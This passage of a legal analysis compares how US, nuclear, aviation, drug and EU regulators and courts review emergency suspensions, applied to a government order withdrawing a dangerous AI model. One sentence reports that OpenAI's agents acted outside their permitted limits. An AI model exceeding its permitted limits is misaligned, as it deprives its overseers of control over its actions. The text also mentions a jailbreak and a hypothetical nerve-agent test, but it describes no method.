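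This reading narrows the power but could make the facts harder to check. A judge can count protesters outside a building, but, as Alito pointed out, deciding whether the army is "unable" to help would require a survey of the country's military needs. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on a narrower ground, thought the President would have "great discretion" in making that finding.

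### Tariffs and the emergency-powers statute

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court again ruled on the limits of an emergency power. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The statute applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. Critics argued that trade deficits were hardly unusual because they had lasted for decades. The Court held 6–3 that the President's power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them, so it didn't need to decide whether either emergency was real.

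An order against an AI model would fit this statute better than a tariff does, because the statute lets the President "block" or "prohibit" certain transactions. But the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the exemption for informational materials, which Legion LegalTech raised in its suit, might protect a model's answers. A developer could also argue that a weakness found by an American company in an American product is not a foreign threat, and the government would answer that foreign hackers will exploit it. A court could rule on the property requirement and the exemption without reading the test report, and after the tariff case a developer's lawyers would probably raise those two issues first.

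### The Alien Enemies Act

In March 2025 the President invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets him detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". He proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was carrying out such an attack at the direction of Venezuela's government. In April the Supreme Court confirmed that people held under the Act are entitled to judicial review of "questions of interpretation and constitutionality", a phrase that doesn't clearly cover the President's factual claims.

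Judge Fernando Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, held in May that he could not question whether the proclamation's factual statements were true. He still ruled against the President, because the conduct it described was not an invasion or a predatory incursion as the 1798 law uses those terms. This is even weaker than sufficiency review, which requires at least some material to support the finding. Under Rodriguez's approach, an exaggerated proclamation could survive if its drafters alleged conduct that fit the law's terms, while an honest one could fail.

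In September 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, also held by two votes to one that the President had probably misused the Act. Judge Andrew Oldham dissented because he thought courts had to treat the President's declaration as conclusive. The full court set the ruling aside at the end of that month to rehear the case, so the ruling is not a precedent.

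One of the proclamation's central factual claims was doubtful. In an April 2025 memo, American intelligence analysts concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang's activities in the United States. The memo became public in May through a freedom-of-information request. But a judge who may not question the proclamation's stated facts cannot use the memo to reject them, even though it is public.

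### A classified evaluation as the declared fact

In these cases judges were more willing to enforce the limits of a power than to reject a president's account of events. Immergut did reject one, and could because the events happened in public. Portland's police had their own records of the protests, so Oregon could answer the government's declarations with evidence of the same kind. She also needed no expert to see the contrast between "War ravaged" and twenty protesters.

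If the President declared an emergency over a classified evaluation of an AI model, the developer could run its own tests but couldn't be sure they matched the official evaluation. A customer or a state government would have even less evidence to offer. Alito would have upheld the Chicago deployment without special deference, largely because the government's facts were unrefuted. A secret report goes unrefuted even if it is wrong, because the people who could refute it haven't seen it.

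Secrecy also strengthens the usual argument for deference, that the President has better information than a judge. Just Security argued in 2025 that the administration's conduct had badly weakened the traditional reasons for trusting the executive on security. Judges may therefore be justified in being more suspicious, but they can't identify what is wrong with a test from suspicion alone.

Reading the evaluation *in camera* would help a judge spot an absurd or missing finding, but the judge would not learn of a second evaluation that the government had left out of the file, perhaps from an agency that tested the same model and found little to worry about. The Venezuela memo shows that the government's own analysts can disagree with a proclamation. A judge reviewing an AI emergency could order officials to hand over every assessment of the model, including any that contradicted the President's.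 Under the Ninth Circuit's test, though, one plausible alarming report might still be enough.

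## Emergency suspensions in nuclear power, aviation and medicine

Regulators of radioactive materials, aircraft and medicines also act on alarming reports before the affected party has responded. But they mostly work under rules that already state what an immediate suspension requires and how that party can challenge it. None of these rules covers AI models.

### When the Constitution lets officials act first

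The *Mathews* balance often favours a hearing before the government takes something away. But the Supreme Court has long made exceptions for danger, and in 1908 it held that Chicago could destroy spoiled food without first holding a hearing.

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) concerned a statute that required federal inspectors to halt a mine at once if it posed an imminent danger to the public. The Court rejected mine owners' argument that they were entitled to a hearing before the shutdown. Congress had defined the danger fairly precisely, as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the mine before anyone could fix it. An owner could also ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The Court did not think the procedure was unconstitutional just because inspectors would sometimes be wrong.

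In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the federal agency that insures bank deposits had suspended a bank president after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the suspension, holding that an important government interest can justify postponing the hearing in limited cases that demand prompt action, if there is "substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless or unwarranted". The hearing must then follow promptly. The statute allowed up to 90 days between the banker's request for a hearing and a decision. The Court accepted that limit but warned that an unjustified delay would at some point violate the Constitution.

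In *Mallen* the assurance came from the grand jury, which was outside the agency and had found probable cause. A grand jury hears only the prosecutor's side, so this safeguard is modest, but it is more than the agency's own assertion. An agency that suspends an AI model based on its own classified test would have nothing comparable unless somebody independent had looked at the result. Lutnick's June order against Anthropic looks even weaker on the promptness of the later hearing, because the export statute gave the company no hearing unless the government sought a civil penalty.

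### "Adequate evidence" in nuclear licensing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and other uses of radioactive material. It can suspend a licence under section 2.202 of title 10 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Orders*, as of July 2026). The wording may have changed since, because the Commission is rewriting its rules under a 2025 executive order with a November 2026 deadline (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). A suspension order must set out the alleged violations or hazardous conditions. It can take effect immediately if the Commission finds, for stated reasons, that public health, safety or interest requires this or that the violation was wilful.

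The licensee can demand a full hearing on the order. It can also file a separate motion to set aside the order's immediate effect, on the ground that the order rests not on "adequate evidence" but on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The licensee must first support this motion with sworn statements or other evidence. The Commission's staff must then persuade the presiding officer, usually a panel of the agency's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, that the evidence for the order is adequate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) made these separate burdens explicit after one of the Board's judges worried that the old text might require the licensee to persuade the presiding officer. According to the same document, the presiding officer should generally rule within 15 days. The presiding officer may hear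 live witnesses but can't allow subpoenas or discovery, and the order stays in force throughout.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Advanced Medical Systems, Inc* (1994) gives the fullest reading of "adequate evidence". The Commission compared the test to probable cause. The staff need reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a cautious person to believe both that the charges are true and that the order is necessary. The Commission had already declined to require proof that the charges are more likely true than not, because the public could be at risk while the staff collected the extra evidence.

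Advanced Medical Systems, an Ohio company, serviced machines that treat patients with a beam of radiation. In October 1986 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended the company's service work on the basis of interviews with past and present employees, who said that unauthorised technicians had been repairing the machines, sometimes without radiation monitors. The company admitted most of the work but argued that replacing a timer, for example, was a simple job done outside the treatment room. The Commission answered that the timer controls how long the patient is exposed to radiation.

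The company also offered a statement from a hospital physicist who had found no safety problems in two hospitals' machines during the shutdown. The Commission dismissed this as hindsight. The relevant facts were those the staff knew in October 1986, and the physicist had not contradicted any of them.

This test is close to the sufficiency standard, but a nuclear licensing panel must also consider whether the information was reasonably trustworthy. The D.C. Circuit did not have to do so in its 1999 ruling on terrorist designations. Under the nuclear test, the developer's lawyers could respond to the invented report of 46 dangerous answers out of 50 by asking whether anyone had checked the grading program against a human chemist. The chemist's reading of the answers would probably count as evidence too, even if it came after the order, because it would reveal an error in evidence the staff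 already had.

The staff let the company resume work under conditions in February 1987, less than four months after the suspension, but the Commission did not decide the case until June 1994. A criminal investigation caused part of the delay. The Commission created the separate, faster motion in 1992, too late to help this company.

An order can also take immediate effect without much sign of danger. Safety Light, a small maker of self-luminous signs, missed at least 11 of 60 monthly payments into a fund for cleaning up its site because it used the money to pay employees and suppliers. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board left the suspension in force (*In the Matter of Safety Light Corporation*, 2005) because the company had knowingly broken a licence condition, which was enough to make the violation wilful. The judges noted in a footnote that a recent four-month inspection had found the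 site adequately run, which seemed to undercut the regulator's staff's claim of an urgent safety risk, but they did not have to decide that point.

### An order that failed the test

Joseph Shea was a vice president of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company that runs nuclear plants. On 24 August 2020 the Commission's staff banned him from nuclear work for five years, effective at once. They alleged that he had dismissed an employee, Beth Wetzel, partly because she had raised concerns about a workplace where people were afraid to speak up. They charged him with deliberate misconduct, which requires that the person knew his act would cause a violation.

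Shea produced evidence that he had taken advice first. The company's lawyers had investigated and concluded that Wetzel had made a series of unfounded accusations against her supervisor. A review board of executives and an outside auditor had then agreed that dismissing her would not break the rule against retaliation. The staff had no direct evidence of what Shea believed, so they argued that he knew the rule and that retaliation is inherently intentional.

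The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board voted two to one to set aside the ban's immediate effect (*In the Matter of Joseph Shea*, 2020), reasoning that a person can know a rule without knowing that he is breaking it. The dissenting judge thought it enough that Shea understood, or should have understood, his duty to comply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sided with the majority in January 2021. It agreed that the staff's burden "is not heavy", but held that the staff need adequate evidence of every element of the charge and had none about Shea's state of mind.

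The same approach would matter under a statute like the invented one, which requires an imminent danger to life. Strong evidence that a model can help make a nerve agent would not make up for no evidence about when anyone might use it.

Shea succeeded, but the ban stayed in force for nearly five months, because the panel took six weeks to rule on his motion and a ruling against the staff has no effect until the Commission itself has considered it. The staff had also proposed to fine the company over Wetzel's dismissal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order (Granting Joint Motion for Termination)* (2021) records that they dropped that case in November 2021, days after the panel had ruled on part of it.

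### An emergency order in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can immediately suspend or revoke the certificate of a pilot, mechanic or airline by declaring an emergency. Appeals go to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board. The timetable below comes from the eCFR's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings*, as they stood in July 2026. Weekends and holidays do not count in the first three steps.

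| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The certificate holder asks a Board judge to review the emergency | 2 days after receiving the order |
| The FAA replies to any reasons the holder gave | 2 days after the holder serves the petition |
| The judge rules on the emergency, without a hearing | 5 days after the Board receives the petition |
| The holder appeals against the order itself (the petition counts as an appeal) | 10 days after the FAA serves the order |
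| The FAA files its complaint | 3 days after it receives the appeal or the judge rules on the emergency, whichever is later |
| The holder answers the complaint | 5 days after the FAA serves it |
| A judge holds the full hearing and gives a decision at the end | 30 days after the Board receives the appeal |
| The losing side appeals to the full Board | 2 days after the decision |
| The parties file their written arguments | 5 days for the appeal, then 7 for the reply |

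In the first review, the judge assumes that the FAA's factual allegations are true and decides, under section 821.54(e), whether aviation safety would probably suffer if the order were put on hold during the appeal. For example, if the FAA alleges that a mechanic signed off repairs he never made, the judge assumes that he did so and considers whether he can safely keep working for another month.

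Under the current text, however, the judge "is not so limited" to the allegations and must, where appropriate, admit evidence from both sides about whether the emergency finding was proper. The mechanic could show, for example, that he had stopped repairing aircraft months earlier. The rule is less clear about evidence on whether the repairs took place. It still tells the judge to assume the allegations are true, and the new evidence must concern the emergency, so the rule most naturally means that a dispute about what happened waits for the full hearing.

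If the judge finds no emergency, the order is suspended until the appeal is over. Otherwise the certificate holder stays grounded. Neither side can appeal this ruling, although the full Board may later make comments on it that bind judges in future cases.

At the full hearing, the FAA has to prove its case. Both sides can call witnesses and can demand documents from each other beforehand. On a further appeal, the Board asks whether "a preponderance of reliable, probative and substantial evidence" supports each finding, meaning the alleged facts must be more likely true than not. A false allegation can therefore ground a pilot for about a month, but after that the FAA can't rely on the assumption that its allegations are true.

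The first review can finish in a week because the judge is not allowed to examine the facts. The review would be of little use to an AI developer whose only objection was that the test was wrong, since the judge would assume that the model had given 46 dangerous answers. It would be much more useful to a developer that accepted the result but had already installed a better filter.

### Phenformin and the "imminent hazard" power

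In medicine, the health secretary may suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health", under section 355(e) of title 21 of the U.S. Code. The secretary can't delegate the decision. The maker then gets prompt notice and the chance of an expedited hearing. Joseph Califano was the first secretary to use the power, in July 1977, when he suspended phenformin, a pill for adults with diabetes.

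Phenformin could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. A consumer group had asked for the suspension in April. In May the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began the ordinary process of withdrawing the drug and held a public hearing on the emergency request. Its drug bureau drew on manufacturers' data, foreign research and hospital reports to estimate the risk:

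- Between 0.25 and 4 users in every 1,000 developed lactic acidosis each year, and between 0.125 and 2 in every 1,000 died of it.
- That death rate was 5 to 80 times higher than for other widely used drugs that were known to kill some patients even when properly used.
- Between 4 and 60 patients would die each month.
- The ordinary process could take another 6 to 12 months, in which 10 to 700 people might die.

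The highest estimated death rate was 16 times the lowest, so the bureau was very unsure how dangerous the drug was. But even at the lowest monthly estimate, several patients would die before the ordinary process could finish. Califano also considered how likely the drug was to lose its approval, what would happen to patients who had to stop taking it, and whether a lesser measure than suspension would protect patients. The makers had changed the label in January, but he concluded that this would not reduce use quickly enough.

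Seven doctors and six patients sued to block the suspension. Judge Corcoran ruled against them in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), two days before general sales had to end. He asked only whether the decision was arbitrary and capricious. The plaintiffs argued that an imminent hazard means a crisis, and that data available for years could hardly reveal one. Corcoran instead used a broader definition from pesticide cases, under which a hazard is imminent if serious harm is substantially likely during the time the ordinary process would realistically take. He also accepted the FDA's explanation that it had understood the size of the risk only after re-examining the old data.

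Under that definition, whether a harm is imminent depends partly on how fast the agency works. A harm expected in eight months is imminent if the ordinary procedure takes a year, but not if it takes six weeks. A court that read an AI statute the same way would give slower agencies broader emergency powers. That seems perverse, but the alternative is to let people be harmed while the agency completes its procedure.

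Corcoran did not decide who was right about the medicine. He wrote that the court had to assume at that stage that the projected deaths were valid, and that a decision isn't arbitrary just because respectable scientists disagree about the question. He also found it irrelevant that other drugs might be just as dangerous, because the Secretary could deal with phenformin first. DJI's complaint about unequal treatment failed in 2026 for much the same reason.

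His review still left some room to challenge the accuracy of the figures. The plaintiffs said they would eventually show that the bureau's conclusions had no foundation, and Corcoran wrote in a footnote that a suspension based on such data would arguably be arbitrary. He also denied the government final judgment because the two sides still disagreed about important facts.

The emergency action in *Forsham* was slow. Three months passed between the petition and the order, and sales continued for up to 90 days more so that patients could change treatment. Four of the thirteen plaintiffs had spoken at the public hearing, and three others had sent written comments. Califano also planned a way for the few patients who needed the drug to keep getting it, much as Lutnick later let approved organisations regain access to Mythos 5. The case is therefore good authority for acting on disputed estimates,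 but it gives little support for acting overnight without hearing from anyone.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

These agencies can often prove a violation more easily than a danger. Advanced Medical Systems' licence incorporated the company's own manual, which said who could do which repairs. The agency's staff had to show who had done the work and why such work could expose people to radiation. AI developers have no such licence, and the government does not publish its testing framework and classifies its thresholds. To suspend a model, an agency would have to prove the danger directly, from a test with no agreed pass mark.

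Licensing would give officials better evidence, but *Safety Light* suggests it might also make developers easier to shut down. A licensed company can be shut down at once for knowingly breaking a licence condition, even if the breach has put nobody in danger.

The phenformin estimates also depended on counts of how many people had used the drug and how many it had harmed, which AI regulators mostly lack for their products. Norway and Canada had already taken phenformin off the market because of what happened to patients there. Reports of AI incidents exist, but a model has no history three days after its release, and nobody knows how many people have tried to misuse it. The lack of past victims would not by itself defeat an order. In the radiation case the Commission required only a reasonable threat of harm, and the FDA's 1977 regulation allowed officials to find an imminent hazard before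 anyone had been hurt. But everyone understood how a faulty timer could injure a patient, whereas experts disagreed about whether the Fable 5 jailbreak gave attackers anything new.

Officials and judges also learn from repeated cases. Morgan Lewis reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 the year before. Only some of these would have been immediate suspensions, but over decades such actions have produced decisions that a lawyer can cite on what "adequate" means. The first official to suspend a model under a new AI statute would have no such decisions to cite.

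Evidence from AI evaluations can be easier to check than evidence in nuclear or aviation cases, because another team can often repeat a model test, perhaps within the 30 days that aviation allows before the full hearing. A licensing panel can't rerun a technician's repair, and the FAA can't repeat a flight.

Secret evidence would be the hardest part of an AI case to fit into the aviation procedure. The aviation rules generally forbid either side to communicate privately with the judge about the merits, so the FAA ordinarily can't give the judge a report that the pilot hasn't seen. Using a classified test as evidence would require either an exception to that rule or an expert for the developer who is allowed to read it. Getting that expert a security clearance could easily take longer than the 30 days.

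## The European Union: proof that the stated facts are true

A grounded American pilot gets a full hearing within about a month, where the regulator must prove its allegations. European Union courts require something similar even in security cases. If the EU freezes a man's money because officials suspect him of financing terrorism, and he sues, the officials must satisfy the judges that the facts behind the suspicion are true. This is the clearest form of the accuracy standard. The leading case concerns a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, but the same courts would review an EU decision to take an AI model off the market.

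### Kadi and the summary of reasons

On 17 October 2001 a committee of the United Nations Security Council listed Kadi as an associate of Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. The United States, which had put him on its own list five days earlier, had requested the listing. The EU applies the committee's list through its own regulations and froze his assets on 19 October without showing him any evidence.

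The EU's General Court dismissed his challenge in 2005, holding that it could hardly review a measure that only carried out a Security Council decision. On appeal, the Court of Justice disagreed in 2008 and annulled the freeze. It accepted that officials may freeze assets before telling the owner, who could otherwise move the money, but held that they must give him the grounds and hear his answer as soon as possible afterwards. The Court left the freeze in force for up to three months so that officials could do this.

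The UN committee then released a summary of its reasons, about a page long. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sent it to Kadi and gave him less than three weeks to respond. He replied in detail, pointed out that Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had each investigated similar claims and decided not to pursue a criminal case, and asked for the evidence. The Commission had received only the summary, so it had no evidence to give him. It still renewed the freeze in November 2008.

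The General Court annulled the renewal in 2010. The Commission, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the United Kingdom appealed, and thirteen other countries supported them. They argued that judges should step in only for an obvious error, because a freeze is a precaution and not a punishment. They also argued that states give the UN their intelligence in confidence. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union in a public opinion before it rules, also recommended only a limited review of the merits.

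### What officials have to prove

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that advice in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013). It held that a freeze needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis" and that reasons that only sound convincing are not enough. At least one reason that could support the freeze by itself must be "substantiated".

The officials carry the burden of proof, so the listed person does not have to prove that he has no links to terrorism. The judges can ask for any relevant evidence, confidential or not. Officials needn't hand over everything, but if they produce nothing, the judges decide from the summary, the person's reply, and the officials' answer to it. An EU judge who can't tell whether an allegation is true has to disregard it. In a 1999 review of American terrorist designations, by contrast, Judge Randolph upheld the Secretary's decision even though he said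 he had no way of assessing her reports.

The summary contained five allegations. The Court asked whether each was specific enough for Kadi to answer, and then whether anyone had proved it.

| Allegation | Kadi's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He directed the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity that had worked under an organisation co-founded by bin Laden and joined al-Qaeda in 2001 | He was a founding trustee, but the charity did relief work and had stopped operating by 1998 | Specific, but officials produced no evidence of a link to terrorism |
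| In 1992 he hired a Mr Al-Ayadi, who had agreements with bin Laden, to run the charity's European offices | He wanted help for Balkan refugees and had no reason to suspect Al-Ayadi | Specific, but too old by 2008 without further evidence |
| A militant leader said in 1995 that the charity had supported fighters in Bosnia | He did not know the man and had supported no fighters | Specific, but nothing allowed the judges to check the statement |
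| He was a major shareholder in a Bosnian bank where people may have planned an attack on an American facility | He had invested for commercial reasons, and auditors' reports did not suggest that the bank funded terrorism | Specific, but officials produced no evidence of the planning |
| He owned Albanian firms that passed money to extremists | He denied it | Too vague, because it named no firms, dates or extremists |

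Kadi won because the Court found that nobody had proved the allegations "in the face of detailed rebuttals". It did not find him innocent, and even a true allegation can fail this test. In the earlier example of a one-paragraph memo about a model that really is dangerous, a court would strike down the order unless officials could support the memo with evidence.

The accuracy standard is also compatible with a low standard of proof. The summary said only that planning sessions "may have" taken place at the bank, and the Court accepted that officials may freeze assets on suspicion, provided they show that the suspicion is justified. A statute could let an official suspend a model on reasonable suspicion and let a court check whether the facts behind the suspicion were true.

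The judges thought the 1992 hiring might have been enough to justify the original freeze but not to justify keeping it six years later. By the same reasoning, an old test result might not justify keeping a model offline once its developer had replaced the filters.

### Evidence that one side cannot see

The Court of Justice did not require officials to show Kadi all the evidence. Security may justify withholding evidence from the person concerned, but not from the judges, who decide whether the secrecy is necessary. If they find that it isn't and officials still refuse to disclose the evidence to that person, the judges decide the case without it.

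If the secrecy is necessary, the judges can consider giving the person a summary of the evidence. They must also assess how much less weight the evidence deserves because the person could not answer it. The American court in *Al Haramain* did not make that assessment when it read the classified file and was confident that the charity's answers would have changed nothing. An EU judge who reads a secret report of 46 dangerous answers out of 50 should take into account that no chemist working for the developer has seen the report.

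The Court of Justice of the European Union had gone further six weeks before its *Kadi* judgment, in *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013). ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen with a British wife and eight children, had lived in Britain for 15 years when the government excluded him on security grounds. A British tribunal upheld a later refusal to let him in. It acknowledged publicly that he had seen "little of the case against" him and nothing on "the critical issues". It believed some of his evidence about his travels and contacts, but rejected his denial that he had been involved with an Algerian armed group, and gave its reasons only in a secret judgment. Special advocates argued for him in the closed hearings, but once they had seen the secret material, they needed the tribunal's permission to discuss the case with him.

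The Court of Justice held that a government must prove that disclosure would harm security, and that judges may not presume this. Even then, the person must learn the essence of the grounds "in any event". The evidence itself can stay secret, for instance if it would expose an informant. The English Court of Appeal applied this ruling in January 2014, according to WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014).

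In an AI case, the essence of the grounds might be that the model gave novices useful instructions for a nerve agent in a government test. The questions and answers would be the evidence. The distinction works less well when the ground is itself the secret, such as a new way of attacking encryption. Under *ZZ*, a government must disclose the essence of even such a ground, so it might have to choose between explaining the danger to the developer and losing in court. But *ZZ* interpreted a law on the free movement of EU citizens, and the *Kadi* judgment describes a summary of secret evidence as an option for judges to consider, so a company might not get quite the same guarantee.

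### Predictions and the Tetra Laval merger

Both men faced allegations about the past, whereas the claim that a model is dangerous is largely a prediction. The EU's best-known ruling on predictions comes from competition law.

In October 2001 the Commission prohibited a merger between Tetra Laval, the world's leading maker of cartons for liquid food, and Sidel, the leading maker of machines for producing plastic bottles (LawFuel). The Commission predicted that the merged company would use its hold over carton customers to dominate the market for bottle machines by 2005. The company might, for example, offer those customers loyalty rebates or make them buy both products together.

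The EU's lower court annulled the prohibition a year later for lack of convincing evidence. In January 2003 the Commission cleared the merger, subject to commitments from Tetra Laval (European Commission (2004)). It still appealed the annulment, and lost in the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005).

The Court accepted that the Commission has some discretion in economic judgments. But judges must check that the Commission's evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and can support the conclusion. The lower court had found, for example, that a machine built to fill bottles with fizzy drinks can't be used for juice. That was true, but it did not prove the Commission's claim that machines for sensitive drinks such as juice were a distinct product. The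 claim that a model "finds new attacks on modern encryption" could fail in the same way if the attacks were real but affected no system in use.

A prediction of this kind depends on chains of cause and effect that are "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish". The Court of Justice therefore considered the quality of the evidence especially important. The US Supreme Court drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *TikTok*, treating the difficulty of predicting what China would do as a reason to defer to Congress. The European approach seems better for a frontier model, because a finding is most likely to be wrong about the steps between a test result and actual harm.

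Under *Tetra Laval*, the facts must be accurate, but the prediction of harm need only be plausible. The Commission had examined the merger in that case under a regular procedure, so the case offers little guidance on how much evidence officials can gather overnight.

### Do governments withhold intelligence or drop cases?

The governments in *Kadi* warned that states give the UN committee intelligence on condition that it stays confidential. If judges uphold a listing only when they can see the intelligence behind it, a state may let the listing be struck down rather than disclose the intelligence, and a dangerous person's funds would then be unfrozen.

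In 2008 France refused to show the EU's General Court part of the material behind the People's Mojahedin's place on the EU's terrorist list. The court annulled the listing that December, and the EU removed the group in January 2009.

Still, the accuracy standard can't be the only reason states withhold intelligence. Since 2009 an independent UN official, the Ombudsperson, has reviewed requests to leave the al-Qaeda list. Kadi told the Court that the Ombudsperson had complained, in a first report in January 2011, of a lack of access to classified information. The Ombudsperson could only make recommendations, so states were withholding information even where no judge could overrule them. Kadi also said that the Commission had never tried to get more than the summary.

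The governments told the Court that the UN had removed "a great many" names after it began reviewing its list regularly. They presented this as an improvement in people's rights and did not describe it as a loss of security. Some of those names had probably never belonged on the list, while others may have come off because a state would not share what it knew. There seems to be no separate count of each group, so it is hard to say how much the standard reduces security.

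The objection is weaker for AI because the Commission can test a model itself, without relying on anyone else's informants. It would apply in full if the warning came from a foreign intelligence agency. If the US National Security Agency sent the Commission a one-page summary saying that a model was dangerous, and the developer answered it point by point, the Commission would be in the same position as it was with Kadi.

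### The AI Act's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The most advanced models may pose a "systemic risk", such as helping with chemical weapons or large-scale cyberattacks, so their providers have extra duties. The table gives the facts each power requires, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*.

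| Article | Power | Factual trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | A scientific panel sends the AI Office an alert | "Reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk |
| 91 | The Commission asks the provider for information | It needs the information to assess whether the provider complies with the Act |
| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model | The information gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or the Office is investigating systemic risks |
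| 93(1)(b) | The Commission requests measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| 93(1)(c) | The Commission requests that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None beyond "necessary and appropriate" |

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts and has already met, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Its alerts must describe the relevant facts and give reasons. To evaluate a model, the Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The law firm CMS reported that the draft rules for evaluations also covered the model's weights and the computers that run it.

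Article 93 sets a threshold of evidence for the milder measures but none for a withdrawal. A provider would argue that the Commission can't need less evidence to remove a model than to demand a better filter. The Commission could answer that the word "necessary" already requires evidence, since a withdrawal is hardly necessary if the concern is unsubstantiated. No court has decided the point, but a judge who followed *Kadi* would want proof of the facts on either reading.

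Although the Act calls these measures "requests", Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply. The fine can be up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because of these fines, a court would probably treat a request to withdraw a model as a decision that the provider can challenge.

Article 93 has no clause on interim measures. The nearest equivalent is in Article 94, which applies a rule from the EU's law on product safety checks. Under that rule, the provider gets at least ten working days to respond before a decision. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first but doesn't have to. So it could perhaps withdraw a model overnight, but it couldn't order better filters based on a warning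 like Amazon's in June 2026, because that requires an evaluation.

Article 78, on confidentiality, requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests in the information they collect. This mainly protects the provider from outsiders. It doesn't settle how much of its own test the Commission may withhold from the provider.

A separate regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 covers access to the European Commission's file, written observations and the protection of confidential information (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). But it applies only to evaluations and to proceedings that may end in a fine, so a provider facing a withdrawal would have to rely on Article 94 and on the general right to see the file, which the Court of Justice affirmed in *Kadi*. In October the Commission also published draft procedures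 for AI systems, the products built on models, under which companies would see the file only through outside advisers (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### Use of the powers since August 2026

The Commission has used its power to request information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Some went to developers and covered security, independent testing and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so it may have seen the requests arrive.

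After reports that OpenAI's agents had acted outside their permitted limits, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By early December, the Commission was not publicly known to have restricted a model.

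The "AI Omnibus", a package of amendments passed in 2026, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. It left Articles 91, 92 and 93 unchanged.

### A withdrawal in court

Suppose the AI Office asks a model 50 questions about nerve agents in one of its own secure environments. A computer program marks 46 of the answers as dangerous. The Commission declares the matter urgent and has the provider withdraw the model that night, saying only that the model failed a confidential test. The provider asks the General Court to annul the decision.

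The Commission would have to justify its secrecy to the judges. They would probably accept that publishing the questions and answers could help an attacker. It is harder to see how knowing the number of attempts, whether the filters were on, or that a program had graded the answers would help one. If the Commission refused to disclose those details without a good security reason, the judges would have to disregard them, and a score of 46 out of 50 would prove very little without them.

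Once it knew about the grading program, the provider would ask whether anyone had checked it. The Commission would have to prove that the grades were reliable, though the provider would be wise to answer in detail, as Kadi did. It could put similar questions to its system and have a chemist read the answers. The judges could also appoint an expert to read the original answers in private. If the expert found that 44 of the 46 were useless, the Commission's main factual claim would be false. An American court limited to the administrative record would probably uphold the same order.

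The Commission could still argue that two useful answers about nerve agents are enough, since one proved reason can support a decision. The judges would allow it some discretion in deciding how much danger two answers represent, because that is a technical judgment. But under *Tetra Laval* they would ask whether the evidence included everything needed for that judgment. The evidence would probably need to include a baseline, such as whether a novice could find the same help in a textbook or from a model that anyone can download. A developer in the United States would find it harder to insist on this comparison, because the American court in *DJI* did not require the Defense Department to investigate similar companies.

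Suing does not suspend the withdrawal. The provider could ask the president of the General Court to suspend it, but would have to show serious and irreparable harm, and EU judges don't usually count lost money as irreparable because a company can claim damages later. In the US, Judge Contreras treated Xiaomi's losses as irreparable because the government is immune from such claims. A provider might do better by arguing that it would permanently lose its place in the market.

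Without a suspension, the higher standard could be worth little to a provider because court proceedings take so long. Tetra Laval waited almost a year for its first judgment, and Kadi's dispute lasted nearly twelve years. A provider that needs its model back within weeks has a reason to offer commitments instead of waiting for a judgment. Article 93 lets the Commission make those commitments binding and close the case. If it did so, no judge would review the 46 answers.

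## Secret evidence in British and Indian courts

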